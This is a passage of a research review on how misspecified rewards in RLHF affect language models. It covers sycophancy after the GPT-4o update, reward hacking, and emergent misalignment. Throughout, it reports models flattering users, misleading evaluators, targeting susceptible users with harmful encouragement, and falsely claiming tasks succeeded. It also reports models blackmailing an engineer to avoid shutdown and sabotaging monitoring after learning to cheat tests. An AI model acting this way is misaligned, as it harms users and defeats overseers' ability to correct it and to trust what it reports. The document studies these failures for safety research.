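The question "Which answer do you prefer?" leaves open what the answer should be good for. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was in the wrong. One answer takes the user's side, and another points out that the user started it. Someone who picks the first may find it more pleasant, think it more accurate, or expect it to do more good in the long run, and the preference data are the same in each case. Paid raters can be given instructions that specify which of these counts, but users who click a thumbs-up button get none.

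What people like at the time can differ from what is good for them. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. In an experiment with 2,405 people, those who talked once to a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. But they trusted the model more and were keener to use it again, so a developer relying on their ratings would probably have judged the sycophantic model better.

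Paid raters may favour agreement for other reasons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistaken belief. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that the effect of shared mistaken beliefs is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. People who rate answers in ChatGPT or on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts, whereas OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT mostly judged answers to prompts from customers.

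### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the problem in combination. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence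 that it did so broadly. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more bluntly that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs reward is a plausible but unproven cause.

Changes that look harmless individually can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and three changes each add 0.4 points to the flattering answer. Even with two of the changes, the flattering answer is still 0.2 points behind. With all three it is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to make flattery more common. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights.

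The update looked good in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should do well on them, so the A/B result was weak evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results from users and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call". A clearer specification would not have helped, because OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it ran before launches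 measured it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to take hands-on testing more seriously and to consider an opt-in trial before some releases.

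OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, though it didn't promise to stop using their ratings. The new weighting might help if people eventually tire of flattery or regret the advice they took. It would help less with people like those in the Stanford experiment, who wanted to use the sycophantic model again.

### Training on heart reactions

OpenAI published no measurements of how its new reward affected the model, but Meta published some for a similar reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emojis that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers raised that share to 10% in a set of a million examples, then trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart.

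They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and differed only in the weight for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

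| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. According to the paper's introduction, training achieved this "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. The safety score also fell in both versions. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same person may have written many of them.

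The model said "bye" more often because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which made them worse at finding out what users wanted.

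Answers also became more cheerful, but not longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) cites a related paper in *Nature*, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

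The heart reward also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. This is the opposite of the error that made Mu and colleagues' model refuse harmless requests. Filtering out the examples that caused the low scores barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset those scores. They suggest that a future version could reward predicted hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the scores together. That would probably stop the needless goodbyes if the helpfulness score is reliable.

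### How often reward models favour agreement

Paid raters' preferences can produce a similar bias. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models that had learned from human comparisons. In one test question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." The researchers generated answers by telling a language model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first. On roughly 30–40% of the factual questions, the reward models scored agreement above correction.

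The reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?" The three models gave similar results despite ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

Selecting high-scoring answers raised or lowered sycophancy depending on the direction of the bias on each prompt, as the covariance theorem predicts. This held even though a different language model wrote the answers for that test. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

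The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user could have made answers more confident or encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. Some of the questions are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were small, and companies' own may behave differently.

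Even when raters choose agreement more often than correction, the average reward can still favour correction. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the average reward depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, provided the reward model can fit the raters' choices. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are subtle and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are blatantly wrong and do so 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so correction has the higher average reward. The subtle agreeing answers still score above corrections, however, and strong optimisation pressure would favour them, so training may reward subtle flattery even when raters reliably reject the obvious kind.

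### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when the model agrees with a false claim. For a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, the corrected reward is

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of exp(β · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers and its other answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points above every correction, λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage. If training would reduce agreement anyway, λ is 0.

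This correction gives the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among those that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model does. It therefore preserves as much as possible of what the model learned from the rest of the reward. It doesn't remove existing sycophancy. If the starting model accepts a false claim 30% of the time, the corrected model can too. Calculating λ separately for each prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the researchers suggest one penalty for all such prompts, which would prevent an increase in sycophancy only on average.

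The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, because strong training will reinforce any agreement the detector misses. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with a false claim, and each of these scores 0.5 points more than a correction. The detector catches nine in ten of the agreeing answers but misses the rest, which agree only by implication. With a penalty of 0.5 and β = 10, the detected answers lose their advantage, but training multiplies the odds of the undetected ones by exp(5), or about 148. Under the formula for a perfect optimiser, the model then agrees with the false claim 94% of the time, compared with 99% without the penalty.

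To penalise a model for agreeing with false beliefs, someone also has to know which beliefs are false. An answer key can settle this for trivia questions, but it is much harder to judge a user's beliefs about a business plan or a quarrel with a friend. If developers penalised all agreement, the model would learn to contradict users who are right.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy when selecting the best of several answers. That result supports the general approach but doesn't show whether Shapira and colleagues' formula preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder penalty would.

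### Answers that raters can't check

Raters who want accurate answers may still reward wrong ones if they can't tell the difference. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing models before and after RLHF, using evaluators who were paid more for correct judgements. Thirty-five evaluators were given a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

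| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved after RLHF. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more often passed the evaluators' own tests.

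Wen and colleagues presented this as an effect of ordinary RLHF alone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with that claim. The reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The policy received an excerpt so short that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable from it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

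Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, though the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

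The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as realistic, since people judging long documents often can't check everything. But the missing text left their reward models unable to check any claims, while even a busy rater can check some. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about training with a judge that lacks the facts than about ordinary RLHF. Their control fits this reading, since models trained on actual correctness became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

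Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong this incentive is when the feedback comes from paid raters. They treat users' ratings as a separate case and say that these have already caused the problem in a real product.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A model can often learn something about the user from the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training rewards the model for using that information, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

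In one setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to provide it. In another, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even extreme opinions. The starting model had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

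In the first setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the others. Such a small group can be enough because the formula for the trained policy applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals that the user is susceptible, the best response doesn't depend on how rare such users are. In practice, the model must see enough of these users during training to learn the difference, and 2% was sufficient here. An A/B test would be unlikely to expose the problem, because 98% of users would notice no change and the rest would give better ratings.

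The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed in human safety data, including hh-rlhf, but the harmful behaviour barely declined even when this data made up 75% of the training data. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved, so a developer might have believed the remedy had worked. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

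Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour. In the setting with undecided users, those who did the harmful thing always enjoyed it, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The profiles of susceptible users also hinted that these users were gullible, although the model still learned to target them without that hint. The experiment shows that a small group of users can shape how a model behaves towards them, but it did not measure how many real users reward harmful answers.

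Paid raters are less exposed to this targeting because a model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answers, though it can still learn to please raters in general. Raters who write the prompts themselves, as Anthropic's did for the hh-rlhf dataset, are more exposed because their prompts may reveal their views.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models still have the problem. Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. The study found that almost half of the weaknesses it examined disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users became stronger. In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported that researchers from UNESCO and University College London made popular models abandon established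 climate science by pushing back.

*FIGS* (2026) tested recent models in multi-turn conversations, with about 390 cases per model. It graded sycophancy on a four-point scale, and the first column below counts every grade except the best.

| Model | Any sycophancy | Most severe grade | Any sycophancy with a factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 8% | 7% |
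| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 21% | 7% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test can't show whether changes in how OpenAI uses feedback were responsible. Results may also depend on whether people use a model through its consumer app or its developer interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models both ways and found that the results can differ, so a score from one may not predict the other well.

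The factual prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, so these models could give franker answers without retraining. But *FIGS* also included about 110 cases in which some validation was appropriate, and the same prompt made every model do worse on them. The failure rate rose from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Neither an instruction to be factual nor a request for a preferred answer specifies when to reassure a person and when to correct them.

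*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* warns of a similar problem when users push back. A model that learns never to give in will also stick to its answer when a user has found a real mistake.

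## Can a misspecified reward cause harm far from what was trained?

The needless refusals and flattery described so far appear in situations much like those in which training rewarded them. Unsafe generalisation appears in unfamiliar situations, and it takes two forms. Safety training may fail to carry over to a new situation, so the model behaves well in chats but not when it controls a computer. Training may also reward a narrow fault and lead the model to misbehave in unrelated ways.

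### Safety training that doesn't reach new situations

A model works as an agent when it uses tools, such as email or a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers fictional agent tasks that contained an ethical dilemma, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this.

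Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 was RLHF on chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded behaviour like blackmail, but they now think the main cause is that, where safety training gave no guidance, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on people. Two results support this explanation. In experiments with a smaller model, further reinforcement learning for harmlessness reduced the bad behaviour, which would be surprising if training had caused it. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

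The researchers added examples of the missing situation by training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. This reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, because that reward model was probably inaccurate at scoring conduct in agent tasks. Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

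More varied training also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to ordinary chat prompts used for safety training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the agent tests improved somewhat faster than with the plain prompts.

This kind of failure can happen even when the reward is correct. Raters could judge every chat correctly and the model could still blackmail someone, because no rater compared two answers in a situation where blackmail was possible.

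### A narrow fault that spreads

The second form became widely known through *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues. They used supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment involved no raters, preference data or reward. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

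Betley and colleagues measured this with open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned. When the researchers changed the prompts to resemble coding tasks, the figure rose to 65%.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the model trained on secure answers to the same requests. In the other, it trained on the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second control used identical answers, the insecure code alone can't explain the result, and it also mattered that nobody had asked for insecure code.

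Emergent misalignment differs from the removal of a model's refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an affected model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. According to its review of earlier work, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

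Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The training produced some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

### Why would a narrow fault spread?

The leading explanation is that training makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would give the trained answers. A model has learned from text by and about many kinds of people. A model trained to give bad advice can lower its training loss by making the assistant more like a malicious or sarcastic character, and such characters also behave badly in other ways.

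Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare which features were active before and after training on bad advice. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature because it normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, although the researchers chose the features partly by testing which ones had these effects.

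A simplified calculation shows why the user's request matters. Suppose the model starts with a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant puts a security hole in half of its programs, and a decent one does so in 1% of them, by mistake. By Bayes' rule, one insecure program raises the chance of malice to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the chance stays at 1% however many examples the model sees. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the example matches the results of the two control experiments.

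*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes another route, in which a model that exploits one weakness gradually learns to pursue whatever its evaluator can be made to reward. The model doesn't need a malicious character for this to happen. This route would lead to more cheating on new tasks, but not necessarily to praise for Nazis. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found such a pattern in models that learned to break a task's rules when that increased an automatic reward, and then did the same on new tasks.

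Good behaviour can also spread beyond what was trained. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas covered in training.

### When the fault is reward hacking

It is unusual to teach a model to write insecure code. Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point because training can produce it unintentionally.

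In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which the assistant games the method used to score its answer. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The models went on to game the scoring of new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some also became misaligned in other ways. This was again supervised fine-tuning, so the models copied reward hacking from examples rather than discovering it by earning rewards. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect and found no broad misalignment after training on a control set of similar conversations without the hacking.

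Wang and colleagues tested whether a reward alone could have the same effect. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader model that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. The model became misaligned in many of these cases, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a character other than ChatGPT, such as one with a "bad boy" persona. It couldn't have copied this character from example answers, because a reward is only a number. But the researchers deliberately told the grader to reward wrong answers, which is an extreme form of misspecification.

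*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. The models worked on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where automatic tests determine the reward and can sometimes be passed without solving the problem. The models first learned about possible cheats, either from the prompt or from made-up documents added to their earlier training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the cheating.

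Once the models cheated regularly, they also misbehaved elsewhere. The researchers used six evaluations, ranging from questions about the model's goals to agent tasks in which it could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The automatic tests had never rewarded any of this behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the misaligned models RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training eliminated the misalignment in chat-style evaluations, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agent tasks. A developer who checked only chats would have thought that the RLHF had worked completely. Both forms of unsafe generalisation therefore occurred in the same model. Rewarding cheats had spread misbehaviour to agent tasks, and the safety training did not generalise far enough to remove it.

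RLHF did remove the problem in the kind of situation it covered, so the result is not a reason to skip it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied safety training was effective, as did Kutasov and colleagues in their work on Claude 4.

### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues studied this pattern more closely, again with supervised fine-tuning. They trained models on insecure code and tried to prevent or reverse the resulting misalignment with harmless data. They then tested each model with ordinary questions and with the same questions in a form that resembled the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

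| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chats | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the only cue was an instruction to give the answer as a piece of Python text, and the questions had nothing to do with programming. When the cue was present, the models showed the same broad range of bad behaviour as Betley and colleagues' model, as well as writing insecure code.

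The last row qualifies the original control experiment. Giving a good reason for requesting insecure code protected GPT-4.1 from misalignment on ordinary questions, but some misalignment returned when the question also mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect, at 0.3%.

The order of training also made a large difference. Mixing harmless chats with the insecure code hid most of the problem, while training on harmless chats afterwards removed nearly all of it. A developer could easily miss the remaining 0.41%, because choosing the right cue requires knowing what the bad data looked like.

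### Changing the instruction changes the lesson

If a model becomes misaligned because its behaviour implies bad intent, a different instruction might prevent the misalignment without changing the behaviour. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the idea with harmless habits, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with Spanish answers written entirely in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did little to teach the model to speak Spanish in general.

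They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes. When tested without that instruction, each model was much less misaligned than one trained without it. The instruction had blocked the broader change in character, but the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

The meaning of the added words mattered. One effective instruction stated that the model's code often contained a subtle error. A similarly worded placebo, which stated only that users often asked for code, did not work. Changing the prompt between training and use was therefore not enough by itself.

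Small differences in wording can also matter. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this sycophancy, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. They suggest testing candidate instructions on the model before training, since those that most strongly produced the bad behaviour usually worked best. The correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it worked in training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 where this approach worked, but the approach failed for a base model that didn't follow instructions.

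MacDiarmid and colleagues tried inoculation in reinforcement learning by telling the model that it could use the cheats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview as two of the models trained with it. However, the paper also cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

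An inoculated model may misbehave again when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly while instructing it to do so. Repeating that instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written its own. In other experiments, instructions with the opposite meaning also triggered the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested an invented marker instead of an ordinary instruction, but related words in the prompt still increased misalignment, in one case from 0.21 to 0.51.

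Anthropic's training may be less exposed to this problem because its models generate their own answers during reinforcement learning and reason before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions weakened the effect of the cue, but they did not test full reinforcement learning.

These experiments are evidence that the wording of an instruction in a model's prompt can alter what the model learns from the same answers. The labelling instructions given to raters influence which answers earn a high reward, but the model never sees them. If raters reward answers that take the user's side, rewriting the labelling instructions could stop that. Inoculation would instead leave the ratings unchanged and tell the model during training to take the user's side.

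### How reliable is the effect?

Most of these experiments are artificial. Researchers fill a training set with bad answers, or tell the model how to cheat, to make the effect large enough to study. Wang and colleagues mixed bad answers with correct ones, and misalignment first appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Few developers would knowingly accept so much bad data. Reinforcement learning may need a smaller share of bad tasks to cause misalignment, since *Shortcuts and Boundaries* found that breaking rules for reward could become frequent even when only a minority of the training tasks rewarded it.

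Replications have also given mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment with four open models. They trained control models with the same reinforcement learning on the tasks, but with the cheats disabled.

When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat in most settings. Three of them became more misaligned than the controls on some tests, but the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed. When the models learned about the cheats from documents instead, only the two Olmo models learned to use them. One run of the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but averaged only 12.8% across all the tests. Its control had also drifted towards misalignment,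 so the cheating can't account for the whole figure.

The documents themselves may have caused part of the effect. Golechha and colleagues found that two of the four models became more misaligned after exposure to the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase.

Developers' own checks show that ordinary training need not produce a malicious character. OpenAI examined an early stage of o3's reinforcement learning, before its safety training, and found no misaligned persona. The model also showed no misaligned behaviour on two of the evaluations used by MacDiarmid and colleagues. But it had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during that stage, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of successful hacking. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment,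 though it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

The size of the effect also depends on details that have little to do with harm. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) kept the content of several datasets the same and changed only the format of the prompts, which greatly altered how much misalignment the training produced. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven across test questions. The model's internal response to a question before the harmful training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. Average misalignment across questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a particular situation.

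Further training can reverse emergent misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues' result after 10,000 harmless chats mostly agrees with this. These findings are reassuring about small fine-tuning experiments but less so about agents trained by reinforcement learning, because MacDiarmid and colleagues' model passed their chat tests after RLHF but kept much of its misalignment on agent tasks.

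### Human preferences or automatic rewards?

Very little of this evidence concerns rewards learned from human preferences. Betley and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues used automatic tests of code, and Wang and colleagues used a grader model. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, RLHF was part of the remedy and did not cause the problem.

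*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tested this with preference data, training reward models on pairs from one narrow subject in which the preferred answer was harmful. The reward models then tended to prefer harmful answers on other subjects too, while training on a harmless control set had no such effect. They favoured the harmful answer in 88–98% of cases, compared with 67–71% for a language model trained directly on the same pairs. A narrow fault in the preference data can therefore spread to other subjects in the reward model, before any policy is trained on it. But the researchers chose the harmful preferences deliberately, and raters who misread an instruction would rarely be so consistent.

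*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used the reward closest to people's approval, which was another language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. It extended Williams and colleagues' experiments on user manipulation to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were easy to exploit, and the models learned to treat them worse. Larger models did this less when acting as a life coach, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. Most standard safety benchmarks did not predict which models would be worst, although a sycophancy test helped when the model had to infer what the user wanted to hear.

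Eshuijs and colleagues measured this harm in the same kinds of conversation they used for training. Their results show that rewarding satisfaction can teach a model to exploit people, but not that the exploitation spreads to unrelated tasks.

The persona explanation gives some reason to expect that certain faults in preference data will spread further than others. A model that refuses too often looks timid, not malicious, so over-refusal seems unlikely to lead to sabotage. Encouraging someone's drug use to win their approval suggests a worse character, and might spread further. Nobody has tested this directly, and the misalignment that followed from training on unusual musical tastes is a reason not to rely on intuition about which faults are harmless.

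## Do written rules applied by a grader model work better than raters' judgement?

Developers can write their policy as explicit rules and have a grader model check each answer against them, instead of asking raters which answer is better. When OpenAI did this for refusals, its model refused far fewer harmless requests than one trained on human safety data, but gave harmful answers somewhat more often. Rules work less well when a good answer needs many qualities that nobody has listed, because a model can then satisfy every rule while its answers get worse.

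### From one rule at a time to a model as judge

Raters agree more when they judge specific rules. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow with 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They showed each participant one rule, asked them to provoke the chatbot into breaking it, and then asked whether it had. Raters also labelled a set of conversations in two ways. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule, but only 0.37 on whether it had been harmful in general. (These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.)

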